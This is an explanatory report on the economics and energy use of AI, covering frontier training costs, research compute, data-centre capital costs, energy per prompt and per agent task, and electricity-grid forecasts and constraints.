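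The cost of the most expensive known training run rose about twelvefold in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster rate of 3.5-fold a year for frontier training costs overall. This roughly matches its other figures. Developers use five times as much computation each year, and a dollar spent on chips buys 49% more performance each year, so costs should rise about 3.4-fold annually.

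Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. If costs had kept rising 2.4-fold a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have passed $1 billion around May 2026, but no public estimate shows that it did. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, which still cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4. Either the largest final runs have grown more slowly, or developers no longer reveal enough for outsiders to estimate their cost.

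Some evidence suggests that final runs slowed down for a time. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's smaller final run to advances in post-training, the tuning that follows the main stage of training. Until about September 2024, most developers used a hundred times as much computation on the main stage as on post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that once needed $200 million for the main stage and $2 million for post-training could get the same performance with $20 million for the main stage and the same $2 million for post-training. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors and had little time to try the new methods on a larger model.

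GPT-5 was still expensive to develop. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and the final training run accounted for a smaller share of it. Before GPT-6 came out, Epoch AI expected final runs to grow again, because post-training was expanding so fast that it would soon make up much of the total.

The cost of the final run is also a poor guide to a model's quality. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but didn't seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people in the industry suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods, which come from experiments.

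### Final runs, research compute and the cost of imitation

If experiments make up most of the cost of a model, a competitor that already knows their results could build a similar one for much less. In March 2026, Denain and Wu looked for signs of this by comparing OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their computing costs when they went public in Hong Kong that January.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
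|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $500 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The OpenAI total comes from documents that the company showed investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. Final runs are a small share of the total under other assumptions too. They would be about 7% of a $7 billion total if the company spread the research cost over four years, and about 12% of the total if the $1 billion were the whole research cost.

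The Chinese figures are less certain. MiniMax's higher share depends largely on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family of models, the company's share falls to about 12%, though this is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind those models. Denain and Wu also give two ranges for how efficiently chips run during reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% of peak speed in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Switching between them would change the estimated cost of that stage about threefold.

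A follower can avoid experiments by reading published research, hiring people who know what worked, or training on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A follower that needed no experiments could have reproduced OpenAI's 2024 models for about $500 million instead of $5 billion.

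No company in the comparison came close to that. MiniMax and Z.ai could learn from the leaders but still used 77% and 88% of their research compute on something other than final runs. A follower with MiniMax's ratio would need $2.2 billion to support $500 million of final runs, and one with Z.ai's ratio would need $4.1 billion, so the saving might be 56% or only 19%. These are rough guesses based on companies that spend a small fraction of what OpenAI does, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to decide whether followers need fewer experiments.

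When a developer announces a low training cost, the figure may leave out the experiments that came before the final run. DeepSeek's much-quoted figure, for example, covers only a final run. The cost of experiments also affects the payback model, because a leading developer has to recover all of it, while a follower that copies even half the results can charge less for a similar model.

### What a one-gigawatt data centre costs

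A training run uses a data centre for a few months, but the owner pays for the building and chips over years, during which they may serve many models. Epoch AI has modelled a typical US data centre owned by a hyperscaler, with grid power, Nvidia GB200 servers and one gigawatt of capacity for computing equipment. It would cost $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run.

To combine the two figures, the model converts each purchase into a yearly charge large enough to repay the price and give investors a normal return before the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. The charge is 24% of the price for servers and networking, and 13% for buildings, which last longer. The site then costs $8.5 billion a year, of which servers account for 60%, or about $5.1 billion. All operating costs make up about 11% of the yearly total. Their share would be 19% if the purchase price were simply spread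 over ten years, but that calculation leaves out investors' returns and the need to replace servers before the ten years are up.

The electricity bill follows from the model's inputs. Cooling and other overheads add 14% to the power the computers use, the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year

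The electricity bill is 7% of the yearly cost, close to the 8% in the worked example. The lifespan of the computing equipment affects the yearly cost far more. The site costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven, a difference of ten times the electricity bill. Nobody yet knows how long the current generation of chips will earn a good return.

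The up-front figure looks reasonable compared with a real site. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts. But Epoch AI also produced the up-front figure, so this is a weak check. The model also leaves out on-site power generation, and including it would probably raise the cost.

At these prices, most companies would soon be unable to afford the largest projects. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that, if growth continued, the leading system in 2030 would contain two million chips, need 9 gigawatts of power and cost $200 billion in hardware. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a site of that size would cost about $340 billion, including buildings and power equipment.

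### Memory's share of the cost of a chip

Servers are the largest cost of a data centre, and memory is the largest cost of making the accelerators inside them. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The processor's share stayed at around 13%, and the share of advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory, fell from 19% to 15%. Component prices are uncertain, but even if memory prices were at the low end of their plausible range and all other component prices at the high end, memory's share in late 2025 would still be 54%.

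Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* reports that total spending on AI chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, with memory accounting for about $20 billion of the increase. Part of the reason is that each chip now carries more memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, while the newer B300 has 288.

Memory makes up 63% of the cost of producing an accelerator in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, but a smaller share of what a buyer pays. The figure leaves out the designer's profit, as well as networking, cooling and buildings. Cottier and colleagues put the manufacturing cost of an H100 at about $5,300, less than half of what Nvidia's older A100 still sold for in 2022. If a chip sells for four times the cost of its parts, memory is about 16% of the price. If memory prices then doubled, the price of the chip would rise by 16% if the designer passed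 on only the extra cost, and by 63% if it kept the same percentage margin. Memory has been in short supply, so the designers' choice affects everyone who buys computing power.

### What outsiders can't see

Published prices can be well above what developers pay. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes and found that prices were negotiable and could be substantially lower than listed. The largest customers have private agreements, and Google makes its own chips. Cottier and colleagues' cost model leaves out the data centre building and the purchase of training data.

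Reconstructions start from models that developers have released or announced. If a company abandons a large run, or trains a model only for internal use, outsiders can at best see the cost as part of total research spending. They may then count a failed final run as experiments.

The hardest costs to assign are those that several models share. A large model can generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the larger one's. Including it makes the small model look expensive, while leaving it out may make the large one look like a failure even though it made its successor possible. Audited accounts can establish a company's total spending, but they don't divide it between models, so an outsider with complete accounts still could not say for certain whether a particular model had paid for itself.

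## Measured energy use of training and answering prompts

Electricity is a small part of a developer's costs, but power grids still have to supply it. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 energy estimates for 20 kinds of AI task, includes published estimates of 0.03 to 3.3 watt-hours for one short chatbot answer. Most of this hundredfold spread comes from differences in the models researchers studied and the methods they used. Estimates for the main chat services agree quite well. It is much less certain how much energy people will use as they move from short answers to videos and long AI agent tasks, which need hundreds of times more.

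### What the meter covers

The narrowest way to measure energy use is to read the power sensors in the accelerators. A meter on the server's power supply also measures the power used by the ordinary processors and memory around them. Operators use more power to keep spare machines running in case demand surges or equipment fails. The building also uses energy for cooling and power conversion. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Google's average PUE is 1.09, so overhead adds 9% to the energy its computing equipment uses.

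Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, applied several of these boundaries to one product, Google's Gemini assistant. They metered the servers for a day or longer and divided the energy by the number of prompts. These are the results for the median text prompt in May 2025:

| What the figure includes | Watt-hours per prompt |
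|---|---|
| Accelerators, in the most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 |
| Accelerators, in all data centres | 0.14 |
| The above plus processors and memory | 0.20 |
| The above plus idle machines | 0.22 |
| The above plus cooling and power conversion | 0.24 |

The top row resembles a laboratory benchmark. The full figure is 2.4 times as high but still excludes training, the user's own device and the network outside Google's data centres.

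Few published estimates are this complete. Of the 132 in Bahi's database that give an energy value, 127 include the accelerators but only one fully includes idle machines. Still, five estimates for the default chat services, or for a typical large model in commercial use, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. They are Google's measurement, three calculations by different groups, and the 0.34 watt-hours that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave for an average ChatGPT query without explaining the method. A few tenths of a watt-hour is therefore a fairly safe figure for a short answer in 2025.

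Energy per answer also depends on how busy the chips are. A server normally processes many prompts at once, in a batch, and *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that larger batches can cut energy per token to between a third and a fifth of its small-batch level. Some benchmarks run one prompt at a time, which makes models easier to compare but overstates the energy a commercial service would use. For one version of Meta's Llama 3.1, two measurement methods gave about 0.28 and 1.7 watt-hours per prompt. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) describes a more realistic test, which compares many settings to find the one that uses the least energy while still answering fast enough.

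A life-cycle assessment also counts the impact of making the equipment, which an electricity meter doesn't measure. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) spreads the emissions and water use from manufacturing over the hardware's working life, then assigns each model a share based on the hours it used. If a company replaces its chips after three years instead of six, each hour of computing accounts for twice the manufacturing emissions.

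### Training runs

Emma Strubell and colleagues drew wide attention to the subject in 2019 by estimating that one automated search for a better language-model design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Journalists often quoted this as the footprint of training a single model. In 2021, researchers from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that the search had emitted about 1/88 of that amount, partly because it had used small trial models. They also estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted about 552 tonnes, the figures Zewe cites.

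The 2022 study of BLOOM benefited from access to the machines. Training used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity. Powering the computation itself emitted about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the total was about 50 tonnes including the cluster's idle power and the manufacture of the equipment.

Developers of frontier models rarely publish anything comparable. For Grok 4, Epoch AI started from its estimate of chip-hours:

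246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 0.75 × 2.03 × 1.2 ≈ 310 gigawatt-hours

The chip's maximum power is 0.7 kilowatts, and 0.75 is the share it draws on average. The factor 2.03 covers other computing hardware, and 1.2 covers the building. The result is about 240 times the estimate for GPT-3 and would supply almost 30,000 US homes for a year. The chips account for only about 41% of it, so the total depends heavily on the two multipliers. It also depends on the assumed power draw. Morrison and colleagues note that Meta assumed in its reports on its Llama models that chips ran at full power throughout training. The same assumption would raise the Grok 4 estimate by a third.

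The two published estimates of Grok 4's emissions differ by a factor of two, which may be because they assume different sources of electricity. Epoch AI assumed gas power, at 490 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. If Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used a similar energy total, its lower estimate would imply only about 235 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is far too low for a site running mainly on gas turbines.

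The 310 gigawatt-hours cover only Grok 4's final training run. If that run took the same share of development computing as Olmo 3's final runs, the whole development of Grok 4 used about 1.7 terawatt-hours. ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. At Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours each, a year of prompts at that rate would use about as much electricity as Grok 4's final run. Development therefore adds noticeably to the energy use of a chat prompt. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of development.

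### The disclosures by Google and Mistral

Google reported that its median prompt emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. These figures are based on the best energy measurement available from a commercial service, but Google summarised that measurement and converted it into carbon and water in ways that produced lower numbers than other reasonable methods would have.

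Elsworth and colleagues estimated the median energy per Gemini prompt by calculating the average for each model that serves Gemini, ranking the models, and taking the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. They preferred the median to the mean because a few prompts, with very long text or on underused machines, consume a disproportionate amount of energy and would make the mean unrepresentative. The median is useful to a user who wants to know about a typical prompt, but a grid planner needs the mean, because the unusual prompts use electricity too. If nine prompts in ten took 0.24 watt-hours and the tenth took 4.7, the median would be 0.24 but the mean would be 0.69.

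The carbon figure uses *market-based* accounting, which gives a company credit for the clean energy it buys. By this method, Google's electricity emitted 94 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024. The *location-based* figure, which reflects the grids where the data centres are, was 345 grams. Using it raises the median prompt's emissions from 0.03 grams to about 0.09. Google followed an accepted accounting standard, and its purchases may help to finance clean power, but the electricity its data centres used was much dirtier than the market-based figure suggests.

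The choice between market-based and location-based accounting also changes how important manufacturing looks. Google attributes about 0.01 grams of emissions per prompt to making the hardware and to other sources besides purchased electricity. These emissions are 30% of the market-based total but only 11% of the location-based total.

Google's water figure of 0.26 millilitres covers cooling at the data centre but not water consumed at power plants. Epoch AI's Grok 4 estimate assumes about 0.6 litres per kilowatt-hour for gas-fired generation. Adding water use at that rate would raise Google's figure to about 0.4 millilitres. Even at five times that rate, the total would be only about 1 millilitre.

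This is still far below the best-known estimate, by Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and colleagues, of half a litre for every 10 to 50 ChatGPT responses. Their figure includes power plants, so Google's comparison with it is not like for like. But power plants can't explain most of the gap, which probably comes from the older model Ren's team studied (GPT-3) and the energy they assumed for it. Ren told Science News, for *Generative AI is an energy hog*, that the estimate was too low by a factor of four. In the same article, David Patterson, a Google engineer, questioned the science behind such numbers and said that an accurate answer would require working closely with a company like Google. He later co-authored the Gemini study, which supports his doubts about the outside estimates, although outsiders can't check the internal data it uses.

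*Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports a broader life-cycle assessment of Mistral Large 2. Mistral, the model's French developer, carried it out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the work. Simon Willison, a software developer, thought the method sounded robust. Training and 18 months of use together produced 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water, and depleted mineral resources by the equivalent of 660 kilograms of antimony, the standard unit for this kind of impact.

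Mistral reported 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token answer. These are about 38 and 170 times Google's figures, but they don't show that Mistral's service is that much less efficient, because the measurement boundaries differ and the answers may differ in length. Mistral did not publish the energy per answer, so outsiders can't compare the two on the same basis. According to The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment*, the company called its assessment a rough estimate because the industry has no established standard. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy use, but this requirement doesn't oblige them to publish it.

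### Reasoning, video and agents

The company figures describe short text answers. For heavier work, the best measurements come from open-weight models on known hardware. Chung and colleagues tested 46 models in 1,858 configurations and counted only the energy the GPUs used. An ordinary conversational answer used 0.05 watt-hours on average, and an answer to a problem that required reasoning used 1.3 watt-hours, about 25 times as much.

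Reasoning models generated about ten times as many tokens, and each token took more energy. As a model generates text, the chip's memory stores a record of the preceding text. Longer answers take up more of that memory, so the chip can serve fewer users at once. Qwen 3 32B, a Chinese open-weight model that can answer with or without reasoning, handled up to 512 conversations at a time but only 128 reasoning problems. Compared with conversations, its answers to reasoning problems were 11 times as long, used twice as much energy per token, and took 23 times as much energy each.

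The energy used to generate a video can depend more on the number of frames and the resolution than on the size of the model. Generating one clip took between 7 and 322 watt-hours. The most demanding model, HunyuanVideo, produced 129 frames in high definition. Nvidia's B200 chip typically used 35% less energy than the older H100 for text, but only 4% less for video.

Agents are harder to measure because one instruction can set off hours of work. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens. About 0.4% of those tokens were text the model wrote, and about 96% were stored context that the agent reread at every step, which takes much less energy per token than processing new text.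 He estimated energy use at 150 watt-hours per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290.

His token counts are exact, but the energy per token is an assumption because Anthropic doesn't publish it. He is also a heavy user. A direct measurement gives some support to the scale of his estimate. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) metered twelve attempts at engineering tasks on a local machine, and the median attempt used 79 watt-hours. The machine drew only 25 to 34 watts on average but ran for hours.

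Smaller jobs use far less energy. *AgentStop* (2026) reports that small agents on consumer devices used 0.1 to 0.35 watt-hours on a failed attempt at a research question. Agents' energy use therefore varies by a factor of a thousand or more between jobs.

Users have little financial reason to save electricity. At the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes for a large data centre, a 150 watt-hour prompt uses just over one cent's worth of electricity.

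### From one prompt to a billion a day

A billion prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours each comes to:

1,000,000,000 × 0.24 Wh × 365 ≈ 0.09 terawatt-hours a year

All the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so this is about 0.02% of their total. The next table gives the same calculation for heavier tasks, using Bahi's central estimates and ranges.

| Task, a billion times a day | Watt-hours each | Terawatt-hours a year | Range |
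|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | 0.09 | – |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 to 12 |
| Short video | 124 | 45 | 1.6 to 345 |
| Job for a coding agent | 150 | 55 | 22 to 106 |

The ranges deserve more attention than the central estimates. Nine of the ten figures behind the reasoning estimate come from a single modelling study. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) uses the same study's figure of 33.8 watt-hours for one long GPT-5 prompt with intensive reasoning. The estimate for agents is Hausfather's own, so it adds no independent evidence.

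A small share of heavy tasks can account for most of the energy used. If one prompt in a hundred went to a coding agent and the rest were ordinary chat, a billion prompts a day would use about 0.63 terawatt-hours a year, seven times as much as if every prompt were ordinary chat. The agents would account for 86% of that energy, but the median prompt would still use 0.24 watt-hours. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave agents ten jobs a day, the agents would use about 550 terawatt-hours a year, close to the 565 that the research firm Gartner projects for all data centres in 2026.

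The IEA draws a similar conclusion from the companies' disclosures. Ten billion queries a day would use only about 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, even at 1 watt-hour each, which is a high estimate. Developers must therefore be planning most of their new capacity for something other than simple chat, such as training, video or agents, but those that publish energy per query haven't said how much goes to each use. Without that breakdown, outsiders can't use the energy of a prompt to predict how many power plants the industry will need.

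### What has fallen tenfold

In April 2026 the IEA reported that the energy used per AI task had fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, a rate it called unprecedented in energy history. Whether that figure is right depends on what is held constant when the task is measured again a year later.

The IEA's own sources suggest a slower fall in energy use when models are compared at the same level of text prediction. The computation needed to reach a given level halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year, and leading chips do 30% to 40% more work per watt each year. Together these cut energy use a little less than fourfold a year. Better ways of running models, such as larger batches and less precise arithmetic, would have to account for the difference.

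Google reports a much faster fall, with the energy of its median prompt dropping 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. It attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. But people sent different prompts in 2025 than in 2024, and the median can exaggerate the effect of a change in which models answer them. Suppose a service has a large model that uses 2 watt-hours per prompt and a small one that uses 0.2. If the large model's share of prompts falls from 55% to 45%, the median falls tenfold while total energy falls by only 15%. Google hasn't published the distribution, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 33-fold fall came from a shift to smaller models. Some of that shift may still be a real gain for users, since a small model in 2025 could be as good as a large one from the year before.

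Neither measure holds the task constant. A programmer who once asked a chatbot for ten lines of code may now ask an agent for the whole program, and both requests count as one prompt. Hausfather's average agent prompt used about 600 times as much energy as Google's median chat prompt, which used 0.24 watt-hours. If energy use per prompt fell tenfold every year, the agent prompt would take almost three years to reach that level, provided that people didn't give their agents longer tasks in the meantime.

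## Electricity statistics, grid limits and forecasts

The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen very fast, but data centres use more electricity every year. The world's data centres used 17% more in 2025 than in 2024, while the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports 3% growth in total electricity demand. The main difficulties are delivering power to the right places on time and deciding who pays for the new plants and lines.

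### National and world totals

The IEA reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centres, which are built mainly to house accelerators, grew 50% in 2025. It expects their use to more than triple by 2030, to about 465 terawatt-hours, implying roughly 140 to 150 terawatt-hours in 2025. The world totals in this table come from Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

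| Terawatt-hours a year | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| All electricity use | 28,200 | 33,600 |
| All data centres | 485 | 950 |
| AI-focused data centres | about 145 | 465 |
| Data centres' share of all electricity | 1.7% | 2.8% |

AI-focused sites accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in data-centre demand in 2025, but used only about 0.5% of the world's electricity. Data centres of all kinds account for about 9% of the projected growth in world electricity demand to 2030.

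The central projection has data-centre demand growing by about 14% a year. It implies growth of about 26% a year at AI-focused sites, half the 2025 rate. If demand at those sites kept growing by 50% a year, they alone would use about 1,100 terawatt-hours in 2030.

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under the Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026). That is 5% above the April projection, though rounding could explain part of the difference.

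The United States has about half of the world's data-centre capacity. In a December 2024 report to Congress, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. It projected that they would use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, a range wider than their total use in 2023. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that total US electricity consumption will rise by close to 2% a year to 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade.

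National averages hide the places under most strain. In some states and metropolitan areas, data centres account for 20% to 30% of electricity demand.

### How forecasters build a projection

The IEA starts from the servers that manufacturers ship and expect to ship. In simplified form:

energy per year = server capacity in service × average load × overhead for cooling and power conversion × 8,760 hours

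Each year's shipments add to the capacity in service and retirements reduce it. The IEA expects manufacturers to ship about 20 gigawatts of accelerated servers a year by 2030. With the average load and overhead that Epoch AI assumes for a typical large site, one year's shipments would use:

20 GW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours ≈ 142 terawatt-hours a year

At an average load of 50%, they would use only 100. Companies rarely publish the load on their servers, so a projection can be badly wrong even if the shipment figures are right.

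Shipments are a good guide for the next few years because chip factories take about two years to build. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that the supply of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. Forecasters have no such limit beyond 2030. The scenarios in the IEA's 2025 report ranged from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours of electricity use in 2035, depending on how quickly people adopt AI, how efficient it becomes and how soon bottlenecks ease.

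Lists of planned projects are a much worse guide to future demand, because developers often apply in several places for one project and some applications are speculative. In Texas, requests to connect large loads, mostly data centres, rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 gigawatts in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. In one count, data centres accounted for about 160 gigawatts of requests. If developers built all of that and ran it at 70% of capacity, Texas data centres would use about 980 terawatt-hours a year, more than the IEA's April projection for data centres worldwide in 2030.

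Earlier forecasts have erred in both directions. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected that the country's data centres would use more than 100 terawatt-hours by 2011, nearly double the 2006 figure. Electricity use grew far more slowly, partly because of the recession and because new software let one server do the work of several. Companies also moved their computing from inefficient server rooms to hyperscale sites. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world's data centres increased their computing output by about 550% between 2010 and 2018 while using only 6% more energy.

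Forecasters once expected efficiency gains to keep demand flat. In 2016, Berkeley Lab projected that US data centres would use about 73 terawatt-hours in 2020, but by 2023 they were using well over twice that, as power-intensive accelerators spread. Some of the earlier savings can't be repeated. A company that moves from a building with a PUE of 1.6 to one with 1.2 cuts its total energy use by a quarter, but the best sites are already close to 1.1, so reaching the minimum of 1.0 would save them only about 9% more.

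The IEA made its first detailed projection in April 2025, and demand that year grew about as it expected. One year of accuracy is weak evidence for a forecast that runs to 2030, particularly because the shipments behind that growth were largely known in advance.

### How much more work the machines did

The IEA's figure of a tenfold yearly fall in energy per AI task, combined with the 50% rise in electricity use at AI-focused sites, gives a rough estimate of how much more work they did:

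growth in work = growth in energy ÷ change in energy per task = 1.5 ÷ 0.1 = 15

AI-focused data centres would have done about fifteen times as much work in 2025 as in 2024, measured in constant tasks. This assumes that the tenfold energy saving applied to all their work, including training, and that their share of the world's AI work stayed the same. The first assumption is doubtful because the saving is a figure for individual user tasks. If energy per unit of work fell only fourfold, which is about what better algorithms and chips alone explain, the work would have grown sixfold.

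Major developers reported that active users tripled and revenue grew fivefold over about the same period. A fifteenfold increase in work would then mean five times as much work per user, which is plausible if many users switched from short answers to reasoning and agents.

### Connections, transformers and turbines

A developer that wants hundreds of megawatts from the grid must first apply to the system operator. Engineers then study whether the network can carry the load safely and which lines or substations need upgrading. They have to study speculative applications too, which delays real projects. *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, from the IET, a British engineering institution, reports that 140 proposed data centres in Britain could need 50 gigawatts in total, 5 gigawatts more than the country's peak demand.

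Grid operators have begun to ask for larger deposits and to connect projects in the order they are ready rather than the order they applied. This removes some speculative applications but doesn't produce more equipment. Transformer makers are short of skilled workers and of the special steel for the cores.

Gas turbines are even scarcer. Orders rose 70% in 2025, to their highest level in 25 years. US buyers ordered about 54 gigawatts, a little over 40% of the total, which implies world orders of about 130 gigawatts. The leading manufacturers can make only 50 to 60 gigawatts a year. Siemens Energy and GE Vernova plan to expand, but mostly within their existing factories, because a long period of weak orders has made them cautious.

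Data centres caused only part of this rush. The IEA could link about 10% of the US orders directly to them. Another 24 gigawatts were for states where data-centre demand is high or growing fast, but utilities there also need power for factories and other new loads. A slowdown in AI would therefore shorten the wait for turbines but not end it.

### Power plants on site

Developers who can't wait for the grid can build their own gas plants. The IEA counted 47 gigawatts of such projects in the United States in June 2026, but many may never be finished. Satellite images from February 2026 showed that construction had not begun on about three-quarters of the capacity the agency could track. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts to be running worldwide by 2030. In the United States, on-site plants would then cover only 6% to 13% of the growth in data-centre capacity.

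Reliability is expensive because turbines need maintenance and sometimes fail. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre buys 100-megawatt turbines that fail independently and are each available 95% of the time. The site needs ten running at once.

| Turbines installed | Time per year with fewer than ten available |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 3,500 hours |
| 13 | about 27 hours |
| 15 | about 28 minutes |
| 16 | about 3 minutes |

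Data centres typically aim for no more than about five minutes of interruption a year. To meet that target, this one would need 16 turbines, or 60% more capacity than its demand, which is within the IEA's range of 30% to 70%. All 16 would stop if the gas pipeline failed, so the site might also need stored fuel or diesel generators.

Spare turbines make on-site gas power expensive. The IEA estimates that it would cost $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour in the United States if turbines were available only 85% of the time, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana pay as little as $60 for grid power. In Europe, where gas costs more, on-site power would cost $190 to $300.

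A developer may still choose to pay $200 per megawatt-hour rather than wait for a grid connection. At that price, Epoch AI's typical one-gigawatt site would spend about $830 million more a year on electricity, adding 10% to its total yearly cost. But the wait for turbines is five years, so a developer that hasn't already ordered them may not save any time.

Turbines also have difficulty following the rapid changes in AI's power demand. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange data, so the site's demand rises and falls sharply. One group of training machines increased its demand from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A typical gas turbine derived from an aircraft engine can change its output by about half its capacity per minute, so a 30-megawatt unit would need more than a minute and a half to make the same increase. If the site is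 connected to the grid, these swings can disturb the voltage for other customers.

Operators can smooth the swings in power demand with capacitors, which release energy within milliseconds, and with batteries, which can supply power for minutes or hours. They can also make idle chips do useless calculations to keep demand steady, but this wastes electricity.

### What flexible demand could do

Grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, so they have spare capacity most of the time. The IEA calculates that if data centres could reduce their demand for 0.1% to 1% of the year, or about 9 to 88 hours, existing power systems would have room for all the new data centres it expects through 2035. *Data centres for grids*, by the energy think tank Ember, also finds that flexibility could reduce grid emergencies and investment in new lines. The IEA's calculation is system-wide, though, so the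 substation where a developer wants to connect may still lack capacity.

A data centre can reduce its demand on the grid by using batteries or generators, by cooling less for a while, or by delaying work and moving it elsewhere. Training can pause more easily than a service with users waiting for answers. Companies that rent out data-centre space often don't know what their tenants are running, and their contracts may penalise any interruption.

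Idle chips are also expensive. The one-gigawatt site costs almost $1 million an hour to own and run, so stopping it completely for 88 hours would waste about $85 million. Few site operators would do that for a small discount on electricity, but they might do it to get a grid connection years earlier. Some grid operators therefore offer *non-firm* connections, which let a site open sooner if it agrees to cut its demand when the grid is short of power.

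Batteries can keep the chips running during such cuts. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of longer-duration batteries by 2030, up from about 5 in 2025. Batteries are most useful for short shortages, since a four-hour battery can't power a site through several days of extreme cold.

### Do data centres raise household bills?

Data centres can raise other customers' bills in three ways. Higher demand can bring more expensive power plants into use, which raises the wholesale price for everyone. Suppliers may have to pay more to ensure enough plants are available at the yearly peak. The utility may also build new lines and substations and recover the cost from all its customers.

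But a large new customer can lower bills by sharing the fixed costs. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours a year, so fixed costs add $100 to the price of each megawatt-hour. A data centre then plans to buy 2 terawatt-hours a year.

| What happens | Fixed cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| The existing grid has enough room | $83 |
| Upgrades cost $200 million a year | $100 |
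| Upgrades cost $400 million a year | $117 |
| Upgrades cost $200 million a year, but the data centre uses only half the planned electricity | $109 |

The top row illustrates the IEA's argument that prices can fall where supply is ample. The bottom row shows why forecasts matter to households. Data centres often reserve more capacity than they use and fill their buildings with servers gradually. In one study, hyperscale sites used an average of 75% of their grid-connected capacity and smaller shared sites used 57%.

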